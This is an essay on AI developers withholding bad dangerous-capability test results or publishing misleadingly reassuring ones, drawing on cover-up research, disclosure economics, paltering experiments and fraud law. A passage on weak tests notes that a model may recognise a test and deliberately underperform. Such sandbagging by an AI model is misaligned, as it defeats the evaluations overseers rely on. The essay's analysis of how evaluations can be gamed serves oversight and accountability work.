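# Withholding Bad Results and Publishing Misleadingly Good Ones in AI Safety Evaluations

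## What is the difference between withholding a bad result and publishing a misleading good one?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release, and publish some of what they find. A company that wants a model to look safer than it is can misuse those tests in two ways. One is *withholding*, which means keeping back a result that would count against the model or its developer. The other is *misleading exculpation*, which means publishing a result that appears to clear the model when the full evidence does not ("exculpation" means clearing someone of blame). In everyday terms, the first is roughly a cover-up and the second a whitewash.

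Withholding a bad result leaves readers without that result, though they may notice that it is missing. A misleading good result is often true, but it leaves readers with a conclusion it cannot support. Neither definition mentions motive. A developer may withhold a result for a good reason, such as the danger of describing how a model helped to design a pathogen, and it may mislead readers out of haste or wishful thinking.

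### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction is a convention of reference works, not a legal rule. Earlier versions of Wikipedia's article "Cover-up" stated it and noted that people use the words loosely, but the November 2026 version no longer includes it. Courts make a related but somewhat different distinction between silence and half-truth.

Dictionaries only partly support the convention. Merriam-Webster defines a *cover-up* as a "usually concerted effort" to keep an illegal or unethical act from becoming public, which fits withholding well enough. But one of the two relevant senses in its *whitewash* entry is also to gloss over or cover up. Only the other sense, to clear a person of blame through a "perfunctory investigation" or a slanted selection of the data, provides a contrast. In AI testing, a weak test corresponds to the perfunctory investigation, and a favourable score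 picked from several corresponds to the slanted selection.

The terms "cover-up" and "whitewash" have also overlapped historically. According to Rawson, in *Words of Watergate*, the scandal that brought down President Richard Nixon in 1974 made "cover up" a household phrase. But Rawson was struck by how constantly Nixon and his aides used euphemisms to make criminal acts sound harmless, so the cover-up also involved a good deal of whitewash.

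The plainer terms are also better because a cover-up, in the dictionary's sense, requires an earlier wrong to hide. A high score on a hacking test is not a wrong, and the developer may have done nothing improper in building the model, so any wrong may begin only with the report.

### Why scholars of cover-ups seldom separate the two

People who study cover-ups for a living mostly treat suppression and false reassurance as parts of one process. Montgomery (2022), in *Concerted Collusion*, examined the aftermath of the Hillsborough disaster of 1989, a fatal crush at a football stadium in Sheffield, England. For 27 years police officers, newspapers and officials resisted the families' attempts to establish what had happened, and much of the blame fell on the supporters themselves. Montgomery, a psychologist, sorted the material into five elements:

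1. participants who went along unwillingly and were unlikely to become whistleblowers;
2. the suppression or withholding of important information;
3. the recruitment of other institutions, until the false account had a critical mass behind it;
4. "owning the narrative", that is, controlling how the public made sense of the event;
5. moral disengagement, the excuses by which people switch off their own consciences.

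Suppression is the same as withholding, and much of what Montgomery describes as owning the narrative is misleadingly clearing someone of blame. At Hillsborough, the same people did both, sometimes in the same edit. Junior officers wrote freeform accounts of the day on blank paper. A group of mid-ranking officers, which their superiors had set up for this purpose, then altered the accounts without the writers' consent. They removed material that reflected badly on the police and added material that could damage the victims' reputations. The deletions withheld evidence, and the resulting official statements cleared the police.

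Hillsborough is a single case, which Montgomery chose because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how often the two acts occur together. A company with a test report is also a much smaller matter than a police force, a national press and a government. Still, the case suggests why the two acts might tend to occur together. People tend to ask questions when a fact is missing, and those who want to keep it hidden need some answer to give.

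Some researchers classify cover-ups by whose wrongdoing is hidden, not by how it is hidden. Roddel (2021), summarizing work by the management scholars Timothy Kundro and Samir Nurmohamed for the University of Notre Dame, reports two common types. In a personal cover-up, people hide their own misdeeds, and in a relational one, they hide somebody else's.

An older line of work raises a more awkward possibility, that there may be nothing to hide because people took care not to find out. Katz (1979), in *Concerted Ignorance*, argued that members of large organizations negotiate what others will expect of them, and that a central issue in the bargaining is what co-workers will know about each other's performance. The conventional picture has passive subordinates deferring to a hierarchy. Katz's people take an active part in arranging their own ignorance. One of the devices on Katz's list is the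 firing that an organization presents as a resignation, which removes an embarrassing fact and supplies a kinder one in its place. (Katz's suggested remedies included regular turnover of staff, presumably because newcomers have not yet agreed to know nothing.)

Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, study a similar problem but are less inclined to suspect a grand strategy. They describe wilful ignorance as a matter of degree that shifts over time and often grows out of small thoughts such as "it is not my job" or "it is risky for my career", with no plan from the top. They also concede that some of it is unavoidable and even useful, since nobody can attend to everything. Similarly, an AI laboratory cannot run every test that somebody might propose, and when it skips one, the reason is usually just budget. Skipping a test becomes concerted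 ignorance when the people who decide against it have a fair idea of what it would find.

### How developers test for dangerous abilities

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and the ability to act without human constraint. In a typical hacking test, the model is given a set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and its score is the share it completes.

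Developers report such scores in a *system card*, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model, introduces its contents as "a set of pre-deployment evaluations". This is accurate, and it does not imply that the card includes every test run before the release. Developers do sometimes publish results that count against them. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The same card mentions testing by METR, an independent evaluator, whose findings Anthropic calls consistent with its own assessment.

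To interpret a score, a developer needs a *threshold*, a level at which it has said it will treat the model as dangerous and act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is difficult to determine how capable a model must be before safeguards against people losing control of AI systems should become mandatory. Even with an agreed threshold, it may be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it, because capabilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well.

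The score itself depends on *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. They can give it software tools, better prompts, more time, repeated attempts or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites work by METR on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps, where differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. It concludes that a claim about capability without an account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

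Testers often let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which can raise the score a great deal. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents on visual software tasks that is unrelated to safety, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 29 tasks in the games category (37.9%) on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts, and 18 (62.1%) within three. If every attempt at every task had carried the same independent 37.9% chance of success, three attempts would have raised the score to about 76%. The real gain was smaller because some tasks were harder for the model than others. It solved ten of the 18 every time and never solved the remaining 11 tasks in the category.

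Whether the higher figure is the honest one depends on the danger in question. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the record of a joint exercise in testing AI agents, suggests that a ten-attempt score may suit cases where a single success is enough. An attacker working on a private copy of a program can fail nine times without consequence, but an attacker on a closely watched network may not be able to. In the same exercise, more effort did not always raise scores. On two sets of hacking tasks, the models' gains levelled off before they had used a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One model kept reaching its token limit, but raising the limit did not help. A low score that stays low when a model is given more attempts or tokens is much stronger evidence of low ability than a low score from a single try.

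### A weak model or a weak test

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out. The model may also have recognized the test and deliberately underperformed, but for a reader of the score this is another way for a test to be weak. The *Singapore Consensus* states more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower limit on the worst the model could do.

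How much should a reassuring result reassure? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate it. ("Red-team" testers play the part of an attacker.) Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, separates the *exculpatory* force of a result, how far it can argue that the risk is acceptable, from its *incriminating* force, how far it can argue that the risk is elevated. Let q₁ be the probability that a test procedure brings out harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptably safe. When n independent runs find no harm, a reader should multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by

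((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

How much a clean run lowers the odds of danger depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀. In one of Kaur's illustrations, the procedure brings out harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, so a single clean run divides the odds of danger by nine. If both figures are 90%, a clean run changes nothing, because it is equally unlikely with either model. If harm is rare, even a long test provides little evidence. For example, if a dangerous model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand and an acceptable model half as often, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.77.

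Kaur allows that clean results can be informative. If the dangerous rate is one in a hundred and the acceptable rate is again half that, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the model is dangerous. "We found no harm" can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, and readers need the test conditions to tell which.

### One model, two scores, four reports

The following case is an invention; no developer has reported these figures. A developer gives a new model a hacking test. With one attempt at each task and no tools, the model scores 12%. With ten attempts and a set of tools, it scores 61%. The developer's alarm threshold is 50%. Consider four things that it might put in the system card:

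1. nothing about hacking at all;
2. "12%, below our threshold";
3. 12%, with a note that the model had one attempt and no tools, and no conclusion;
4. both scores, with the conditions of each.

The simplest way to withhold a bad result is to say nothing about it. The developer has then said nothing false about hacking and has given journalists no number to repeat. Readers who know that developers normally run such tests may wonder why this one is missing, and experimenters can measure whether they do. Silence is less innocent if the card also calls the model safe to release, because the developer is then giving a general assurance while leaving out a result that bears on it.

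"12%, below our threshold" is misleading exculpation. Both halves of the phrase are true, but together they suggest that somebody looked for dangerous ability and failed to find it. The 12% is only weak evidence of safety. To illustrate with some more invented numbers, suppose that one dangerous model in ten would score above 50% under these bare conditions, compared with one harmless model in fifty. A score below 50% then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so a reader who started with a 50% estimate of danger should lower it only to 48%. If the model had stayed below 50% with tools and ten attempts, in a test where nine dangerous models in ten would score above 50%, the same reader could have lowered the estimate to about 9%.

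The omitted 61% is stronger evidence than the 12%. It was scored under better conditions and shows that the model can do the work, which a failure under poorer conditions does not disprove. A developer whose card reports "12%, below our threshold" is therefore both withholding a bad result and publishing a misleading good one. The 12% can mislead readers only because the developer has left out the 61%.

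The developer might answer that it had fixed the threshold in advance for tests with one attempt and no tools. If so, the sentence applies the company's own rule correctly, and the dispute is then about whether the rule was a good one. Or the developer might say that ten attempts exaggerate the danger, because a real attacker would trigger an alarm on the second. Both arguments are reasonable, but readers can weigh them only if they know about the 61%.

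The card that gives 12% with its conditions and draws no conclusion is the hardest to classify. It still withholds the higher score, but whether it also misleads depends on the reader. A specialist will see "one attempt, no tools" and discount the figure heavily, and may even guess what is missing. A reader new to the subject will see a small number next to the word "hacking" and feel relieved. Misleading exculpation involves a result that *appears* to clear the model, so this card meets the definition for some readers and not for others.

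A developer that reports both scores in the card neither withholds the bad result nor publishes a misleading good one. It may still argue that the model is fit for release, for example because its safeguards block hacking requests, and outsiders can test that argument. The two scores don't show what caused the rise, however, because the developer changed the number of attempts and the tools together. If each attempt at each task had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would raise the score to about 72%, so repetition alone could account for the whole rise. The tools may instead have caused most of it. Only a further test, with ten attempts and no tools, would begin to separate the two effects.

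Misleading exculpation, unlike withholding, doesn't require a bad result. Suppose the developer never runs the stronger test because the team has a good idea of how it would come out, an example of Katz's concerted ignorance. The 61% result then doesn't exist, so a developer that stays silent withholds nothing worse than the 12%, and an investigator who demanded every result would find nothing alarming. Yet publishing "12%, below our threshold" still misleads the public just as badly as before.

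## When do readers see through silence, and when through a selected result?

Economists have worked out when readers can correct for a missing result and when they can correct for a selected one, and experiments have tested whether people do. In theory, silence is usually easier to see through than a selected result, but real readers are more trusting than the theory assumes.

### When everyone knows that a result exists

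Suppose a developer gives its model a safety test scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, and every score is equally likely before the test. The developer can publish the true score or stay silent, but it cannot publish a false one. Readers know that the test took place, and the developer wants them to rate the model's safety as highly as possible.

If every developer in this position stayed silent, readers could only assume the average score, 0.5. Any developer that scored above 0.5 would then do better to publish. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones is 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too, and the average drops to 0.125. Each round halves the estimate, until only a developer that scored zero has no reason to publish. Readers end up knowing every score, even though no rule requires disclosure.

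Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the argument separately in 1981. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the argument's central condition, which is that the sender must be able to prove any true claim.

The argument that withholding defeats itself is fragile because it depends on publishing doing the developer no harm. Suppose publishing hurts the developer as much as losing 0.1 on the safety scale, perhaps because the details would help a competitor or somebody trying to build a weapon. Let x be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing is then worth x − 0.1, and silence is worth x/2, the average score of developers below x. These are equal at x = 0.2, so every developer below 0.2 stays silent, and readers cannot tell a 0.19 from a zero. Avoiding this harm is also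 an honest reason for silence, so a developer with a bad score can give it as an excuse.

### When there may be no result

In 1985, Ronald Dye described a more troublesome case in which readers may not know whether the sender has any evidence and a sender without evidence usually can't prove that it has none. A developer can show people a test report, but it can hardly show them that no report exists.

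Take the same safety score, but suppose that only half of all developers have one. The others ran out of time, or their test broke down. A developer with a bad score can now pass for one of them. Let t be the score below which developers hide their results. Half of all developers have no score, and their models' average safety is 0.5. A further t/2 have a score below t and hide it, and their average is t/2. A reader who meets silence should therefore estimate the model's safety at

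(½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) / (½ + t/2)

A developer whose score is exactly t should be indifferent between publishing and silence, so the score readers infer from silence must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers withhold every score below 0.41, and readers can't prevent this even by reasoning perfectly.

In this example, about 71% of developers are silent, and about 29% of the silent ones are hiding a score. Readers rate every silent developer's model at 0.41. The hidden scores average only 0.21, so readers rate those models about twice as high as they should. The models of silent developers with no result average 0.5, so readers rate them too low.

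Developers hide less when readers are surer that a result exists. If readers put the probability at p, developers hide every score below q/(1 + q), where q is the square root of 1 − p. That cutoff is 0.24 at p = 90% and 0.09 at p = 99%. In theory, then, requiring developers to list the tests they had run, even without the scores, would lead them to disclose most of the scores too. Developers with something to hide therefore have a reason to keep the list vague.

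### A pass chosen from several

Suppose the developer publishes a passing result on a certain kind of safety test. A dangerous model passes this kind of test with probability 0.3 and a safe model with probability 0.9, and the reader initially considers the model equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If the developer ran one test and would have published the outcome either way, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

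Suppose instead that the developer ran five such tests and published the best result. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so it passes at least once 83% of the time, while a safe model almost always does. After seeing the published pass, the reader should put the probability of danger at 0.83/(0.83 + 1.00), or about 45%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

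If the model passed one test and failed four, a reader who saw all five results should be 99.9% sure that the model is dangerous, because that record is about 800 times more likely from a dangerous model than from a safe one. The statement "The model passed our safety test" is true in all of these cases.

A suspicious reader can only guess how much to discount the pass. If half of all developers run one test and report it honestly, and the other half report the best of five, a reader who knows this but cannot tell them apart should settle on about 37%. That is too harsh on the honest developers and too lenient on the others, much as in Dye's case. But a reader who suspects silence doubts developers that have published nothing, while a reader who suspects selection has to doubt every developer with good news, including those that tested once and reported honestly. A reader may reasonably think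 this unfair to developers that have published a result.

Jiang studies a version of this problem in finance. A new hedge fund trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors, and the manager then shows them part of the record. The investors don't know when trading began, so however long the record is, the manager may have cut off earlier losses. In Jiang's theory, the manager can drop only the beginning of the record and cannot pick out the good weeks, and this limit helps investors. When two starting dates make the fund look equally good, the manager chooses the earlier one, because a fund with a short history could not have produced so long a record. Managers may even leave in some early losses. An AI developer has more freedom than Jiang's manager, since it can leave out any test, early or late.

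### Tests designed to be passed

A developer can also influence the result by choosing what to test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who gathers evidence in secret and can misreport it only within limits. Applied to AI safety, its main example starts with readers who believe that a model has a 25% chance of being safe. The developer can design any test at no cost, but it can earn a certificate only if its evidence puts the chance of safety at 50% or more. It gains nothing if readers' final estimate is below 40%, one unit if the estimate is between 40% and 80%, and three units if it is 80% or above.

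If readers could watch the developer design the test, the developer would choose a demanding one, which either shows the model to be dangerous or raises the chance of safety to exactly 80%. A model would pass about 31% of the time, since 0.25/0.8 is 0.31. The developer would not keep to this test if it could design the test in secret. Readers who expected the demanding test would treat the certificate as showing an 80% chance of safety, so the developer could run a slightly easier test and earn the certificate more often. It would have the same reason to keep making the test easier, until passing showed only the 50% chance of safety that the certificate strictly requires. Readers foresee this, so they take the certificate to mean a 50% chance of safety, and the developer earns it half the time.

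The developer in this example tells readers everything it has learned and deceives nobody, but it has taken care to learn little, which is closely related to Katz's concerted ignorance. The secrecy also hurts the developer, whose expected gain is 0.5 units, compared with about 0.94 when readers could watch. Adding a second certificate that requires a 90% chance of safety raises the gain to about 0.83, because the developer then has a reason to run a much harder test. Readers do best when the developer can prove only conclusive good news, since it then has to find out the truth. No existing test can prove a large AI model safe with certainty, but the result still shows that a certificate that is easy to earn can discourage the testing that would have earned a better one.

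Two related papers complicate the conclusion that readers should always be able to watch the sender choose a test. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) builds on Dye's case, with tests that sometimes produce no usable evidence. If that happens often enough, the sender chooses a bare pass/fail test over a detailed one, because there is little point in learning exactly how bad a result is if the sender will hide it anyway. In that case, the pass mark is higher when the sender chooses the test in secret than when the choice is public, the opposite of what Escudé's example might suggest.

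In Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, the sender pays both to gather evidence and to have it certified. Readers never do worse, and often do better, when they can't see whether the sender gathers evidence. This is because a sender they can watch can credibly choose to learn nothing, while an unwatched sender is tempted to look in the hope of finding good news worth certifying. This argument for secrecy depends on the sender being free not to test. If a law or a customer requires the test, the developer can no longer choose ignorance, and secrecy loses its main advantage.

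### What readers do in experiments

All of these theories assume that readers work out what a sender would do and adjust for it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a simple game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

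In the safety score example, readers who trust silent developers even slightly too much overrate them by a factor of two. Suppose everyone knows that a score exists, but readers assume that silent developers have some score s above zero. Developers will then withhold everything below s, so the true average of what they withhold is s/2. If readers later see the hidden scores and lower their estimate to s/2, developers will withhold only scores below s/2, and readers will again be wrong by a factor of two. Starting from 0.5, four such corrections bring the estimate down to about 0.03. People reading system cards seldom get to make even one, because a withheld result normally stays withheld.

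The best evidence on true but misleading statements comes from research on bargaining. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses the word *paltering* to mean actively using true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and bargained face to face with a buyer who, unknown to them, worked for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for housing, and the buyer planned to build commercially. When asked about this, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered, for example by answering that they had only developed residential property before.

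Paltering worked almost as well as lying. Sellers who heard the truth would accept $53.6 million on average, those who heard the palter $46.5 million, and those who heard the lie $45.2 million. The difference between the palter and the lie was not statistically significant. Only 8% of sellers believed the buyer would build commercially after hearing the palter, compared with 92% after hearing the truth. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyer's real plans. Trust in the palterers then fell sharply, by about as much as trust in the liars.

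So people don't discount a true statement for what it leaves out, at least when they have asked a direct question and the answer sounds relevant. The sellers were students playing for a few dollars, and a professional reader of safety reports should do better. But someone reading a system card can't ask a follow-up question on the spot, as the sellers could have.

The experiment does not show that a misleading truth deceives people more often than silence does, because no buyer simply kept quiet. Rogers and colleagues expected misleading truths to deceive more often because silence works only if the other person fails to ask. They cite an earlier study by Schweitzer and Croson, in which people bargained over a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who did not ask a direct question never heard about the fault. Asking one made sellers far more likely to admit it, though some lied. Direct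 questions therefore work fairly well against silence but much less well against paltering, which is often a way of answering them.

People also seem to find paltering easier on the conscience than lying. In another of their experiments, 550 people online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some chose between telling the truth and lying outright, and others between telling the truth and making the true but misleading remark that the car had started well in the cold last week. The lie gave an 80% chance of a sale and a one-dollar bonus, the remark 60%, and the truth 30%. Of those offered the remark, 71% chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie, even though the remark was less likely to earn the bonus.

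Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 57% said they misled people by omission. Only 21% admitted to outright lies. While 32% thought they were being honest when they paltered, only 23% thought so when they left a false belief uncorrected. That fits the idea that a company's staff might feel better about a misleading figure than about a missing one. These numbers need some caution because one co-author, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of falsified data in other papers, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who collected the data for each study. Three other co-authors reported there that Gino was involved in the executive survey but in none of the experiments.

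### Why cover-ups last

If readers can't be relied on to see through silence, someone else has to disclose the bad result, and colleagues are best placed to do so. But in three studies reported in *Understanding When and Why Cover-Ups Are Punished Less Severely*, Kundro and Nurmohamed (2021) found that when people hid someone else's misdeed, members of their own group punished them less severely than outsiders did, apparently because insiders saw the act as loyal. People who hid their own misdeeds got no such leniency. An engineer who buries a bad result to protect the team's launch is closer to the first case, and may find colleagues forgiving.

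Outside investigators have a different weakness: they grow less suspicious over time. *Cover-Ups* (Bloch and Kranton, 2024) models an executive who knows that an employee is doing harm and decides in each period whether to report the employee or hide the harm. Prosecutors or journalists decide each time whether an investigation is worth the resources. The more often executives report wrongdoing themselves, the less reason outsiders have to investigate.

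An investigation that finds nothing makes another one less likely. Suppose investigators think it 70% likely that an organization is hiding something, and that an investigation would find it nine times in ten. If they find nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 19%. But if the organization was hiding something, the investigation has given it a misleadingly good result. An executive who gets through one investigation without being caught therefore faces less scrutiny and has more reason to continue the cover-up. Bloch and Kranton find that, if conditions otherwise stay the same and there is no final period in sight, the probability of a cover-up keeps rising.

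Penalties have a mixed effect for a similar reason. A heavier penalty for early cover-ups makes executives more likely to report early. But investigators know this, so they think an organization that has reported nothing is probably clean, and they investigate it less thoroughly. The few executives who still hide the matter are then less likely to be caught. *Cover-ups* (Bloch and Kranton, 2022), an earlier manuscript of the same work, includes a two-period simulation. Raising the first-period penalty from zero to 0.5, on a scale where the executive's benefit from hiding runs from −0.5 to 0.5, lowered the overall chance of stopping the wrongdoer from 66.1% to 63.6%. Raising the second-period penalty from 0.01 to 0.5 increased that chance from 62.0% to 63.6%.

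These differences are small and could change with other starting numbers, but they imply that lawmakers who want to catch as many wrongdoers as possible over time should make penalties rise from one period to the next. If the harm is so grave that stopping it early matters most, penalties should be heavy from the start, with leniency for executives who come forward immediately. The severe harms at issue in dangerous-capability evaluations seem to be that grave.

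The theory also predicts that investigators who build their careers on exposing cover-ups would choose to investigate less if they could commit to a policy in advance. This is because an executive who expects an investigation reports the matter, leaving the investigators nothing to expose.

### Which assumptions fit AI evaluations

Large developers commonly test for hacking ability, so readers would notice if a new system card omitted those results, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to some extent. But almost nobody outside the company knows whether it also ran the test with better tools and ten attempts. In the invented case of the model that scored 12% on a bare test and 61% on a stronger one, the missing 61% is therefore much closer to Dye's situation. Because the developer has published the 12%, many readers won't realize that anything is missing.

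The theories also assume that published scores are true, or at least that the sender cannot misreport them freely. Outsiders can check some scores by running a public test on a released model. They generally can't check a score when the developer used private questions, an unreleased version, or a version without its usual safeguards, so in these cases the conditions for unravelling are weaker than they seem.

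A less obvious problem is that these senders always want readers to believe the same thing, whereas an AI developer has several audiences. A hacking score that worries a government may attract a customer who wants software tested for flaws, so the developer has a commercial reason to publish it even though it counts against the developer on safety. Few customers would pay for a model that deceives its users or helps to make a pathogen, so silence is probably more of a problem for those dangers than for hacking.

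The calculation with five tests treats them as independent, but real tests seldom are. Two hacking tests may share tasks and tools, so a dangerous model that passes one for some accidental reason is likely to pass the other. If all five tests always gave the same result, picking the best would do no harm, and a pass would still lower the probability of danger to 25%. With five real tests, the probability after a published pass lies somewhere between 25% and 45%. But a developer can run more than five. With twenty independent tests, even a dangerous model would almost certainly pass at least one, so a published pass would leave the reader's estimate at 50%, where it started.

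Bloch and Kranton's theory fits AI companies less well, because its harmful employee stays the same from one period to the next, while developers replace their models every few months. A withheld result may no longer matter much by the time anyone looks for it. Investigators' suspicion probably still fades over time, since it is directed at the company rather than at a particular model. People will more readily believe a developer about its next model if its last three went through outside testing without trouble.

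## Does the law treat silence and half-truth differently?

In most settings, the law treats half-truth more harshly than silence. A person who says nothing about a bad fact usually breaks no law unless they have a *duty to disclose*, a legal obligation to reveal that fact. Courts tend to treat a *half-truth*, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, much like a lie. The law is also harsher on *active concealment*, taking steps to stop others from finding out, than on keeping quiet.

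Judges and lawmakers developed these rules for sellers of land, shares and consumer goods. The rules also apply to a company that sells access to an AI model, but they vary by jurisdiction. How a court would apply them to a system card is partly guesswork.

### Buyers, sellers and hidden facts

State courts make most US tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, summarizes it in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Three of its sections on misleading conduct are relevant here.

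Under § 529, a true statement counts as a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that it is materially misleading because it is incomplete. ("Material" means important enough that it would probably affect a reasonable person's decision.) Under § 550, a party to a deal who deliberately keeps the other side from learning a material fact is as liable for the resulting financial loss as if that party had denied the fact outright. Under § 551, silence leads to the same liability, but only if the silent party had a duty to disclose. The section lists five situations that create one:

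1. the two sides have a relationship of trust, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary;
2. one side has made a partial or ambiguous statement, which will mislead unless it adds more;
3. one side learns something that makes its own earlier, honest statement untrue or misleading;
4. one side said something false without expecting anyone to act on it, and then finds that the other is about to do so;
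5. the other side is mistaken about a fact basic to the deal, and would reasonably expect to be told because of the relationship, the customs of the trade or other circumstances.

Both sections cover half-truths, § 529 as misrepresentations and § 551 as breaches of the duty to disclose. Biggs (2011), writing about New Zealand law, argues that only the first description is right. On this view, the omission makes the statement itself false, so the victim doesn't have to prove a duty to say more, which is often the hardest thing to prove in court.

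A Wisconsin case shows how a duty to disclose can arise. A property company sold a vacant lot to a man who wanted to build a house, and his excavation uncapped a hidden well. He sued, alleging that the company had known about the well. *Ollerman v. O'Rourke Co., Inc.* (Abrahamson, 1980) began from the traditional rule that a seller dealing at arm's length need not volunteer anything. But courts had already made exceptions for half-truths, active concealment, relationships of trust, and facts that only one side could discover. The court let the claim go ahead, but limited the duty to professional sellers of residential lots, who must tell non-commercial buyers about known, material facts that the buyers can't readily discover.

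An AI developer's private test results are also hard for a buyer to discover. But many of the developer's important customers are businesses with their own lawyers, and a judge could easily say that they should have asked about the results.

Concealment can be fraud even without a duty to disclose. In *Rhee v. Highland Development Corp.* (2008), heard by the Maryland Court of Special Appeals, a couple alleged that developers had found an abandoned cemetery with more than twenty headstones on a building lot. The developers had allegedly removed the headstones, redrawn the building lines so that nobody would dig there, and deleted references to the graves from papers bound for the authorities. They disputed all this, but the court had to assume it was true in deciding whether the case could proceed. The court explained that keeping quiet about a cemetery would not ordinarily have been fraud,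 but hiding one could be. The couple could sue even though they had bought the house from its first owners and had never dealt with the developers.

Usually, only the parties to a deal can be liable for staying silent. In *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought*, Lent (1981) considered accountants who worked for a company that owed a bank more than $1.4 million and had agreed to put all its receipts into an account the bank controlled. The accountants knew that the company's president was secretly diverting some of the money, but they kept bringing the bank lists of cheques to approve as if nothing were wrong, and the bank lost over $100,000. The Oregon Supreme Court held that § 551 did not apply because the accountants had no transaction of their own with the bank. They could still be liable for deceit if they had meant to mislead the bank, knew they were doing so, or recklessly disregarded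 the possibility, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide that point.

Hans Linde, one of the judges in that case, complained that the lawyers had argued about the Restatement as if it were a statute. States are free to depart from it. According to a case note on JD Supra, the Texas Supreme Court has neither expressly adopted § 551 nor rejected it.

### A prospectus with no false sentence in it

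English judges drew a similar line in the nineteenth century. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), investors had received a prospectus that did not mention the disastrous debts of the business their new company was about to buy. Lord Cairns thought that mere non-disclosure, however immoral, could not support a claim for misrepresentation. There had to be a misstatement, or else "such a partial and fragmentary statement of fact" that leaving out the rest made it false. (The claimant lost anyway, because he had bought his shares in the market without relying on the prospectus.)

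The classic case of a half-truth is *R v Kylsant*, reported in 1932. In June 1928 the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, under its chairman Lord Kylsant, invited the public to lend it money. The prospectus stated that the company's average annual balance over the past ten years would have covered the yearly interest of £100,000 more than five times. It also listed the dividends paid over many years.

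All of this was true, but the company had made its money during the First World War and the brief boom that followed, and had paid later dividends out of its savings. A ten-year average hides that kind of decline. A company that earned £2.5 million in each of two boom years and nothing in the next eight could truthfully report an average of £500,000 a year.

A jury convicted Kylsant of publishing a statement that he knew to be false in a material particular, and the judge sentenced him to a year in prison. His appeal failed in November 1931. According to *Ample Evidence*, a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, Mr Justice Avory said that the prospectus gave investors figures that seemed to disclose the company's position but concealed it. The extracts from the judgment in Tax Management India (1931) include an older remark from the House of Lords that "sometimes half a truth is no better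 than a downright falsehood". The appeal judges thought the trial judge had been too favourable to Kylsant by asking the jury to find an intent to defraud, because an intent to make people put money into the company would have been enough.

Biggs's view that a half-truth is a false statement holds under some laws but not others. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans and later said he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors had charged him under a statute that prohibits false statements made to influence certain financial institutions. The Court held that this statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true, and sent the case back for a decision on whether his statements were false.

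The *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, covers both misleading statements and some kinds of silence. Under section 2, a representation is false if it is "untrue or misleading" and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. Section 3 covers silence only about information that the person has a legal duty to disclose. Both sections require dishonesty and an intent to gain money or property, or to cause somebody else a loss or a risk of loss. Neither requires that anybody was fooled. The maximum sentence for either offence is ten years, so silence can be as serious a crime as a misleading statement when there is a legal duty to disclose.

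The explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* list possible sources of a legal duty to disclose information: a statute, a contract, the custom of a trade or market, a relationship of trust, or a deal that requires the utmost good faith, such as insurance. Someone who hides a heart condition when applying for life insurance could commit fraud without lying.

### What shareholders can sue over

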